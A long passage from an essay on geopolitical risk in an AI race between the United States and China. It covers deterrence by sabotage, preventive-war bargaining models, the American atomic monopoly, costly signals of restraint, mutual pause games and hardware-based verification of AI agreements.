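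Mazarr would avoid this by giving up the threat of sabotage. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM builds first strikes into the system. He wants states to protect, disperse and duplicate their AI infrastructure so that nobody gains by attacking it, and to stay close enough in capability that nobody falls decisively behind. This would be safer than MAIM if progress is gradual, as he expects. But if recursive self-improvement let one state get far ahead within months, the same protection would make it harder for rivals to stop the leader from seeking dominance.

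Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals could see what they were doing and interfere by hacking instead of with missiles. But weak security also exposes models to criminals and terrorists, and a company whose models can break into well-protected systems has strong reasons to secure them. Companies may therefore settle the level of security before governments do. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

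## Preventive attack by a state that is falling behind

A missile strike on a rival's data centres could start a general war, but a state that expected to be at its rival's mercy within a few years might accept that risk. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects the balance of power to shift against it, though the shift may still be years away. A pre-emptive attack is one made by a state that believes its rival is about to strike.

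### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side conceals its strength or resolve to get better terms, so the two misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other. A state that will soon be much stronger can promise generous terms, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

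Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite as the canonical account of how a shift in power can make bargaining fail despite complete information. The size and speed of the shift matter most. A rising state can compensate its rival only with what it can hand over now. If the rival stands to lose more than that from the shift, and war would do little enough damage, no offer will prevent war.

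Suppose two states dispute control of a region that is worth 1 in each of four periods, and a war now would settle who holds it in all four. The weakening state has a 50% chance of winning today and a 10% chance in each of the three later periods. For simplicity, suppose also that a later war would cost it nothing extra.

War now is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weakening state, minus the cost of fighting. In a peaceful settlement, its rival can give up at most everything at stake in the first period, which is worth 1. In each later period, the rival has to concede only what the weakening state could expect to win by fighting, which is 0.1. The best available peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the weakening state attacks only if war costs it less than 0.7.

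If war would reduce the weakening state's payoff by 0.3, fighting is worth 1.7 to it. A peace that gave it everything in the first period and 0.25 in each later one would be worth 1.75 to it and 2.25 to its rival. The rival could expect at most 2 from a war, so both would prefer this peace. But in the second period, the rival would have no reason to hand over 0.25 to a state that could win only 0.1 by fighting. The weakening state foresees this, so it attacks.

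If p₁ is the state's chance of winning today and p₂ its chance in each later period, it attacks when war costs less than

4p₁ − (1 + 3p₂) = 3(p₁ − p₂) − (1 − p₁)

The term 3(p₁ − p₂) is what the state loses over the later periods by waiting. The term 1 − p₁ is the most its rival can offer today beyond what the state already expects to win. The table applies the same reasoning to three cases.

| Chance of winning in each of the four periods | War now, before its cost | Best peace | Attacks if war costs less than |
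|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | never attacks |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

In the second row the state ends up as weak as in the first, but it weakens more slowly. In the second period it could still expect to win 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by fighting, so its rival has to leave it that much. Peace can be worth 2.2, and the state would not attack even if war caused no losses. Gradual progress in AI could therefore leave a follower as far behind as an intelligence explosion would, but with much less reason to fight on the way.

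The third row describes a leader that expects its rival to catch up. Its chance of winning falls by 0.4, as in the first row, but it would accept a higher cost of war because it already expects to win nine-tenths of what is at stake, which leaves its rival little to offer. On this reasoning, a leader about to lose a large advantage is more dangerous than a state that starts out equal and falls behind.

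### Nuclear retaliation and the fear of losing it

Nuclear weapons change both sides of this comparison. Suppose retaliation would cost the attacker 10, or 2.5 times the value of everything in dispute. The state in the first row attacks only if it expects war to cost less than 0.7, so a 7% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it.

The weakening state's own nuclear arsenal also makes waiting safer. If the stronger rival could not press its demands without risking nuclear war, the weakening state might keep 0.4 in each later period instead of 0.1. Peace would then be worth 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, which is better than a war that destroyed nothing.

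The second effect disappears if the state expects to lose its ability to retaliate. Suppose it believes that its rival will disarm and subjugate it after the first period, and that this would be as bad as nuclear war. Waiting is then worth 1 − 10 = −9. An attack with a 50% chance of stopping the rival and a 20% chance of bringing nuclear retaliation is worth 2 − 5 − 2 = −5, where the 5 is the expected loss from the chance that the attack fails and the rival goes on to disarm the state. Both options are very bad, but the state expects to lose less by attacking.

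A government would rarely be certain of being disarmed, so its decision depends on how likely it thinks that outcome is. With these figures, which include a 20% chance of retaliation, it attacks if it puts the probability of being disarmed above about 35%. That threshold falls to 3% if there is no risk of retaliation and rises to about 84% if the chance of retaliation is 50%. Above a 60% chance of retaliation, the government does not attack even if it is sure of being disarmed.

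The threshold also depends on how bad subjugation would be. If subjugation were half as bad as nuclear war, a government facing a 20% chance of retaliation would attack only if it thought disarmament about 59% likely. A government that expects its rival to destroy its regime but leave its people alive may see this comparison very differently from its citizens. Under the security-only standard, only the citizens' losses count.

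### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was roughly in the position of the leader in the third row. It alone had the atomic bomb, and it expected the Soviet Union to build one. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced American planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans strongly disapproved of striking first.

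The American nuclear monopoly was less useful militarily than it sounds. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, when only about 30 of its bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A preventive war would probably have become a long land war in Europe against a much larger army. In the terms of the worked example, the chance of winning was well below 90% and losses would have been heavy, so it is unsurprising that the United States did not attack.

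The most public calls for preventive war came after the Soviet nuclear test of August 1949, while the American lead was still large but shrinking. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the remark. Days later the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general who ran its Air War College, for advocating a preventive strike.

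The historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that people far more senior than Anderson took the question of preventive war seriously. The title refers to a nuclear advantage that Americans expected to lose. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that if the arms race had to continue indefinitely, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. This suggests that preventive war was a more serious possibility than in pimpale's account, where the idea never got past a strategy exercise.

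American governments rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union on practical and moral grounds. NSC 68, a secret strategy review from April 1950, judged that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet leadership surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. By 1953 the military objection had weakened, because the United States had more than a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union only about a hundred. Eisenhower still doubted that victory would be worthwhile if someone then had to govern a ruined territory stretching from Germany to the Pacific, and at the end of 1954 his administration formally ruled out preventive war.

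Historians can't say how much each reason mattered, because both favored the same choice for most of the period. The evidence from 1952 to 1954 is more encouraging, because the government declined to attack even though the military case for attacking was strongest then. But the president at the time disliked the idea, and a different one might have chosen differently.

American officials did not know when their nuclear advantage would end. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A government that plans to act just before it loses its advantage may find that it has already lost it. This problem carries over to AI, where progress is harder to date than a nuclear test.

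Other parts of the comparison with 1949 do not apply to AI. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to retaliate with until 1949, whereas the United States and China both have nuclear arsenals now. The United States also expected the Soviet Union to become its equal, but a state facing a rival's decisive strategic advantage would expect to be dominated, so its motive to attack would be stronger than any American motive in 1949.

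The Soviet Union was falling behind the United States in 1945. It built its own bomb with the help of spies and kept a large army within reach of Western Europe, but it did not start a war to stop the American nuclear programme. This is only weak evidence that followers are restrained, because the United States already had the weapon and Soviet bombers could not reach the American bomb factories and return. A follower in AI could reach its rival's data centres with missiles before the rival had built the system the follower feared.

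### Declining powers before the nuclear age

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the states most likely to start major wars are dominant military powers that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. When there are only two great powers, he thinks the somewhat weaker one may also attack. Germany in 1914 is a central case. Its generals expected Russia to complete a large expansion of its army by about 1917 and doubted that Germany could win after that, and some wanted war before then. Historians disagree about how much this fear drove the German government's decisions.

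Copeland's claim about dominant states matches the third row of the table. It also suggests that the danger from AI may come less from the follower than from a leader about to lose its lead.

Wars are easier to count than peaceful declines. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without fighting. The Soviet Union fell far behind its rivals in the 1980s, and its leaders gave up their empire in Eastern Europe instead of attacking while they could. Their nuclear arsenal still protected the Soviet Union itself, and the worked example predicts that a state in that position will prefer to wait.

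In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite Copeland for the point that states have gone to war for fear of a rival's decisive advantage. They add that nuclear weapons have not always made governments cautious. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed. They think a state might also risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage in AI.

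The Cuban missile crisis shows that a nuclear power will take serious risks in response to a shift in the balance of power. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted, and the crisis ended in a bargain that included the removal of American missiles from Turkey. That bargain was possible because missiles are easy to see and remove, unlike the knowledge of how to train a model.

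### How likely a preventive attack over AI is

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which pressure to act early could lead to war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings but compares preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. Preventive attacks can include limited strikes and sabotage that never become a war.

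One explanation for the second finding, illustrated by the worked example, is that a leader with a 90% chance of winning has more to lose from waiting than a state that is only an equal. A monopolist would also know that its AGI worked, whereas a follower would have to attack based on a forecast. The monopolist's AI might also have reduced the losses it would expect from an attack, for instance by improving its cyberweapons or its defences.

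Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter, quotes the four variables on which the RAND analysis rests. Each has a counterpart in the worked example:

- The expected shift in power corresponds to how far and how fast the state's chance of winning falls.
- The effectiveness of a preventive strategy corresponds to its chance of winning today.
- The cost of the strategy is the cost of war, including any retaliation.
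- The perceived inevitability of conflict is the state's belief that its rival will use its future strength, by attacking or by making excessive demands.

Peace is likely if the expected shift in power is small, if an attack would probably fail or bring heavy losses, or if conflict looks avoidable. Any one of these conditions can be enough, which helps explain why the overall probability of a preventive attack is low. According to the RAND analysis, an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark adds that slow diffusion of AI through economies and armed forces would lower the risk, because governments would feel they had time to catch up.

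A low probability of war between nuclear powers can still be a large danger. A 1% chance of a war that would kill 100 million people amounts to a million expected deaths. Experts disagree widely about the probability. Patell and Guest place the RAND analysis at the low end of the range and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end. Some of that gap comes from definitions, because Hendrycks and colleagues predict many kinds of sabotage, most of them short of war.

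Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack by hackers or missiles might not eliminate the rival's programme. And the leading countries have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine them going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

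The first of these reasons is weakening. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and in August 2026 the think tank CNAS published its discussion of missile strikes on Chinese data centres. Policymakers who once ignored superintelligence now talk about it in public, though that does not mean they would risk a war over it. The other two reasons depend less on opinion. Data centres will remain hard to eliminate permanently, and both states will keep the ability to retaliate unless one learns to disarm the other.

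Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. That would remove the first doubt, and training a model would no longer look harmless. However, an explosion that needed no new hardware might not be visible.

The other circumstance the paper singles out is Taiwan, which has chip factories and whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. An AI race would worsen those tensions and make a crisis more likely to end in fighting.

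The worked example suggests that Taiwan matters in two further ways. Once a war over the island had begun, both sides would already be suffering many of the losses that war brings, so attacking the other's data centres would add fewer losses than it would in peacetime. China, as the follower, could also slow the United States without striking its territory, by cutting off the Taiwanese chips on which the American lead depends. The United States might respond to a blockade with force, so a war partly about AI could start without anyone having decided to attack an AI programme.

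### Beliefs about an advantage that may not exist

Every quantity in the worked example is the weakening state's estimate. If its government puts the chance of being disarmed at 40% and the threshold for attacking is 35%, it attacks, even if disarmament is technically impossible. Proof that a decisive strategic advantage is unattainable would therefore prevent this attack only if that state's leaders believed it.

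Patell and Guest's argument for American restraint starts from this point. They warn that an adversary that finds American AI development threatening enough may think the risk of nuclear escalation worth taking, whether or not AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would suffer enormously in such a war even if it had a good chance of winning, so it has a selfish reason to care what its rivals fear.

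AI makes mistaken beliefs about relative strength hard to correct. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count aircraft and missiles but not AI capability, and that AI tests are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Two governments could therefore examine the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Both could then go to war expecting to win. Fearon identifies bad information of this kind as a cause of war, alongside commitment problems. These two causes can reinforce each other, since a government that overestimates both its current chances of winning and its rival's future strength has two mistaken reasons to attack.

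Rendall and colleagues note that unjustified fears of a disarming strike are also dangerous in a crisis that began over something else. A government that was calm about AI in peacetime could become much less calm during a confrontation over Taiwan, when it had only hours to decide whether its submarines were still hidden.

Clark concludes from the RAND analysis that if leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are more likely to attack, then informing them raises the risk of an attack, although keeping them ignorant seems reckless. Ignorance would be a poor safeguard because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, the complacency that makes preventive war less likely may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

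Public discussion of an attack can increase the fears that would cause one. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Governments plan for many wars they do not intend to fight, and an exercise might well show American officials how badly such an attack would go. But *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated the CNAS report as a sign of official thinking because a founder of the think tank later worked in the White House. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and pointed out that both countries are nuclear powers. The article is partly propaganda, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately expect, but it does show that American contingency planning is presented to a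 Chinese audience as a threat.

CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. In the worked example, this raises the follower's chances in the later periods, which makes attacking less attractive relative to waiting. A state confident of catching up has little reason to fight, so the leader is somewhat safer when its rival is confident, even though it would prefer to keep its secrets.

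The leader can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Mazarr and the RAND analysis that Clark quotes both favour dispersed and hardened data centres. Suppose these cut an attack's chance of stopping the leader from 50% to 30%, while the chance of nuclear retaliation stays at 20%. The follower would then attack only if it thought disarmament at least about 71% likely, up from 35%. This works even when the leader cannot change what its rival believes, although the follower might wonder why the leader was making its AI programme so hard to stop.

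## Promises, verification and agreements that could keep parity

A follower may attack because it cannot be sure what a much stronger rival will do later. A promise it could believe would remove much of its reason to attack. Patell and Guest consider a promise of *restraint*, meaning that a state decides not to threaten its rivals' survival even if its AI would let it do so easily. Restraint would not preserve parity, because the leader would stay ahead. But it might give the follower's citizens the safety from subjugation that they needed parity for.

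### Why such a promise is hard to believe

Patell and Guest name two obstacles to such a promise. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that the promise has to bind a state that has become far stronger since making it, so a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial by then. Forfeiting $1 trillion would cost the United States about 3% of a year's output now, but only 0.3% if AI made its economy ten times larger. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that a restrained state may turn aggressive once dominance is within reach. Officials' past conduct is a poor guide to whether this would happen, because nobody in government has ever held power of this kind.

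A state can back its promise with a *costly signal*, an action whose cost either gives the rival evidence about the state's intentions or changes what the state will later want to do. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the state incurs the cost.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
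| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | Depositing assets with a third party |

A state can use troops and foreign bases to show that it is willing to fight, but it is harder to show that it will leave others alone, as Patell and Guest demonstrate with a simple game.

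### The signalling game

State A will gain a decisive advantage unless State B stops it. A is either restrained and would gain nothing by subjugating B, or aggressive and would gain a lot. A knows which it is, but B does not. A first sends a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which hurts both sides and always stops A. If B holds back, A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it to subjugate B. For illustration, suppose that each side loses 3 in a war, B loses 10 if subjugated, and an aggressive A gains 10 from subjugating B.

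If A ties its hands, it incurs a penalty only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive A would gain 10 from domination, so it will keep the promise if the penalty is at least 10, and B then has no reason to attack. With a penalty of 4, an aggressive A would make the promise, wait for its advantage and break it. Even when the promise works, B is safe only because A would gain nothing by breaking it. B still cannot tell whether A is aggressive, because both kinds of state make the promise.

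Sunk costs fail because A has already spent the money by the time it gains its advantage, so domination is worth as much to it as before. They also don't show B whether A is restrained, because an aggressive A would pay any sum that a restrained A would. A restrained A would pay up to 3 to avoid a war that costs 3, while an aggressive A would pay up to 13, since avoiding the war also lets it dominate B later. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs can work, because an aggressive A that stood to lose a deposit of 10 would have nothing to gain by breaking its word.

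Tying hands would reveal A's intentions in one case. An aggressive A might fear that B would catch up and threaten it if it left its advantage unused. If A feared this more than an immediate war, and if breaking the promise would lower its payoff by at least 13, it would refuse to make the promise, and B would know that A was aggressive. This is a lot to assume about a government that is trying to avoid a preventive attack.

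The penalties for breaking such a promise are probably small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore that punishment. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since ruling others as a tyrant may be less attractive than outgrowing them peacefully, but they doubt this would be enough.

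### How doubt makes restraint easier

The game so far assumes that A will certainly get its advantage. In practice B is unsure, and it attacks only if it expects to lose more by waiting. With these numbers, B attacks only if the chance of subjugation is above 30%. Patell and Guest derive the same limit for the type shift problem, where B can tolerate up to a 30% chance that a restrained A turns aggressive.

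Suppose B thinks it 80% likely that a decisive advantage is possible, 80% likely that A is on course for one if it is, and 80% likely that A would then use it to subjugate B. B therefore puts its chance of being subjugated at about 51%, and attacks. If A could lower only the last estimate to 45%, which would not require convincing B that A is harmless, the total would fall to about 29% and B would wait.

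Imperfect penalties can help because B does not know how much an aggressive government would gain from domination, and a penalty of 4 deters every government that would gain less than 4. The game assumes that a preventive war always succeeds. An attack on an AI programme could fail and still bring nuclear retaliation, so the real threshold is probably higher than 30%, which makes reassurance easier. It is less useful for two states near parity, because only A has an AI programme in the game. If both did, each would have to reassure the other while worrying about its own safety.

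### Removing the option to dominate

A state could also try to make itself unable to dominate its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It might build AI that cannot design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that refuses to help with such things even when its own government orders it to. A rival that fully believed the guarantee would have no reason to fear the state's intentions.

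The technical obstacles are severe. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. AI that helped with ordinary research could still produce discoveries with military uses. An AI that reliably refused could still help to build a successor that would not. To prevent this, developers would have to lock in a system's aims across generations, which would make mistakes hard to correct and could entrench bad principles.

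More modest measures could begin sooner. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and it could narrow the exceptions that let a president delay telling it about covert action. The Defense Department could bar the use of the most secretive reporting rules for weapons that AI helped design. Each measure is weak alone, and some might backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons would suggest to rivals that such weapons are coming.

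Patell and Guest also explore ideas that they think governments are very unlikely to accept today. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. The threat of losing the chips would deter it only if they were worth as much to it as domination, and no country is likely to hand over something that valuable.

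Weapons could also have built-in limits on their use. A missile could disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace, which requires only tracking its location. A limit that depends on whether someone has attacked would be harder to build, because attacks are hard to identify automatically and both sides would have reason to deceive the system. Built-in limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the arsenal and nobody could secretly remove them.

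### When stopping serves both states

Mutual limits would not depend on the goodwill of whichever state won the race. The usual objection is that each state would be better off racing if the other stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine this objection in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a game in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and take every precaution.

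A state that races moves faster. If it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and both states suffer a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues take this figure from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. A state that wins safely gets 1. Four variables determine the rest:

- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing.
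- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's chance of winning.
- The capability gap determines each state's chance of winning if both follow the same policy.

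Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states follow the same policy. If the rival pauses, a state does best by pausing too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1

If the rival races, the state does best by pausing when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1

The table applies these formulas to several cases.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
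| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C at least 1.6 | C at least 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C at least 0.8 | C at least 2.2 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C at least 0.8 | C at least 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always | C at least 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12% chance, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C at least 3.6 | C at least 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, even though both might end up ruined. Roussel and colleagues call this situation *Preemption*. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the situation is *Trust*, where each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If C is above 8.9, it is *Safe Harmony*, where each pauses whatever the other does. The last two rows show a fourth situation, *Subversion*. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while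 the follower races because cutting corners is its best chance.

Their main result is that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest if the harm from losing control would be large enough compared with the other variables. A smaller advantage for the winner and greater uncertainty both lower the harm required. At W = 1, a value of 1.6 means that the step down from subjugation to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the step up from subjugation to victory. A government that regards human extinction as far worse than foreign rule would easily meet this condition, but one that regards them as about equally bad would not.

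The result also depends on the 15% figure. If racing carried only a 5% risk, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The formulas do follow from the assumptions, however, so the main question is whether those assumptions are realistic.

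Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a pause, which over 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and public concern is only an indirect guide to what presidents believe. VOA reported in November 2026 that President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good", though he also said people had to be careful with it.

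In this game, a mutual pause prevents the catastrophe but does not keep parity, because one state still eventually wins and subjugates the other. If the states are equal and W = 1, each has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. An agreement meant to protect both states would also have to settle what happens once building superintelligence becomes safe.

### What verification would have to show

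The game also leaves out secret cheating, which is the main practical worry. Patell and Guest argue that a rival would have to believe both that the powerful AI systems it knows about lack the ability or inclination to help with domination, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second is much harder to establish, because inspectors would need to track most of the computing power in a country to rule out a hidden data centre. Inspecting known systems also conflicts with secrecy, since an inspector who learned enough to be sure might learn how to build the same thing.

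Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a way to reduce this conflict. Each AI chip would have a second processor in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could confirm facts about what the chip had computed, for example that nobody had used the chip to train a model above an agreed size, without revealing the model. It could also block computations that the agreement forbids.

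Neither side would trust a device that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design it together and justify every choice, or that each bloc supplies its own security processor and the device locks if the two disagree. Inspectors from each bloc would watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them about 63% of the time. With 100, the chance would fall to about 10%, yet a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system.

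Large numbers of chips could still escape verification. Existing chips lack the second processor, and a state could make new chips in secret or move chips to a hidden site and claim they had gone missing. Chips could be designed to stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed, and intelligence agencies would keep looking for violations. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop, so an agreement made soon would have to rely on tracking chips and inspecting data centres.

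Better algorithms would make leaks more serious over time. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that software efficiency has roughly tripled every year. If that continued and a state hid 5% of its chips, in under three years those chips could do as much as all its chips could on the day it signed. An agreement that restrained research as well as computing would slow these gains, but research is harder to inspect.

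### Why the leader may not sign

Leading and trailing states want different things from an agreement. Aarne and Petrie distinguish *balance of power guarantees*, which stop any state from getting far ahead, from *sovereignty guarantees*, which let a state get ahead but stop it from threatening others. Leading states prefer sovereignty guarantees because they give up less.

States could maintain a balance of power by limiting the computing used to train models, limiting their total stock of chips, sharing their best models or building frontier AI in a joint project. Each state could also let the other shut down much of its AI computing by withholding licences. This would give the state that is behind some of the bargaining power that the threat of sabotage is meant to provide, without the need to attack anything. Limits on computing are the easiest of these measures to verify, but they would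 not stop states from finding better algorithms, and the state with more chips could still use them for this.

The United States and the Soviet Union once limited missile defences by treaty, which is a precedent for sovereignty guarantees. But AI may lead to ways of disarming a rival that no treaty has foreseen, and inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research effort to rule them out. If a lagging state accepted a guarantee and an unforeseen weapon then appeared, it could be too weak to renegotiate. It would therefore do better to push for a balance of power while it still had military and economic leverage.

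Aarne and Petrie also ask when a state would gain by breaking an agreement that maintains the balance. They set the value of parity at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0, the same as a catastrophe. Let U be the value of winning the race, D the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and P the chance that the state which cheats first goes on to win. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if

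U × (1 − D) × P < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as parity and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first state to cheat has less than about a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the limit falls to about 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much governments value supremacy.

The same condition shows why a leader is reluctant to join. If U is 1.5, a leader that expects an 80% chance of winning an open race would sign an equal agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. At a risk of 10%, the follower could still win it over with concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to about 1.08. The follower has good reason to offer them, because its own chance of winning an open race is only 20%.

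In Roussel and colleagues' game the follower is the reluctant party, because a leader that pauses still expects to win later and so gives up little. A leader that signs Aarne and Petrie's agreement gives up supremacy, so it has more reason to refuse. In real negotiations both sides might be reluctant, with the follower suspecting that a pause will freeze its disadvantage and the leader suspecting that limits will erase its lead.

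### Late and leaky agreements

The faster AI can progress, the more a cheater gains before anyone notices. Suppose an agreement holds two states at the same level of AI capability, and one of them secretly resumes work. The table shows the ratio of the cheater's AI capability to its rival's when the rival finds out.

| Time before discovery | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
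|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |

At the slowest pace of capability growth, inspections twice a year might be enough. If capability doubled every month, even monthly inspections could leave the honest state facing a rival with AI twice as capable as its own. The table assumes that a cheater can work in secret at full speed. This probably overstates the cheater's lead, since hidden data centres would probably be smaller than open ones.

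This affects P in Aarne and Petrie's condition. If cheating is discovered early enough that the cheater has only a 55% chance of winning, and winning is worth 1.5, keeping the agreement is better even with no risk of catastrophe. If cheating is discovered late and the cheater's chance rises to 95%, the agreement holds only if both governments put the risk of catastrophe above about 30%. A discontinuity may also increase U, because winning would bring more power over the loser. An agreement that lets cheating go undetected could then be more dangerous for an honest state than no agreement, because that state would have stopped its own work while its rival continued.

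Aarne and Petrie compare two chip designs for guarding against cheating. If chips only report what they do, a state that catches its rival cheating can resume its own work at once, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. But both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the race could restart suddenly. If chips enforce the rules themselves, neither state can leave the agreement quickly. But a state that secretly found a way around the rules could use it on many chips while its rival's chips stayed locked. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting alone would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could win a decisive advantage, which they do not consider plausible at present.

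A late agreement has further weaknesses. If AI systems were already doing most AI research when the states signed, a state that broke the agreement could resume research at the faster pace those systems allow. By then the leader might also be far enough ahead to see no reason to sign. States therefore have the most to gain from an agreement before they are sure they need one, but that is also when they are hardest to persuade to accept its restrictions.

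### The case for change in steps

These dangers would be smaller if AI power came gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than some advocates suggest, and to be very capable in some fields long before others. Biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions are so complex and subject to chance that even a highly intelligent system might make uneven progress in them. Someone also has to test a discovery and manufacture a product before either changes the balance of power. He thinks superintelligence will probably require methods beyond today's language models, so different countries may be ahead in different areas.

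If he is right, the main risks are separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen or AI systems causing harm on their own. Missile strikes on a rival's data centres would not address them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and cooperate against threats that both fear. He would combine this with close monitoring of each other's progress and with his alternative to sabotage, which is near-equal capability and well-protected infrastructure. He calls the result *Resilient Equilibrium*. He admits that promises alone would not overcome the lack of trust between the two countries.

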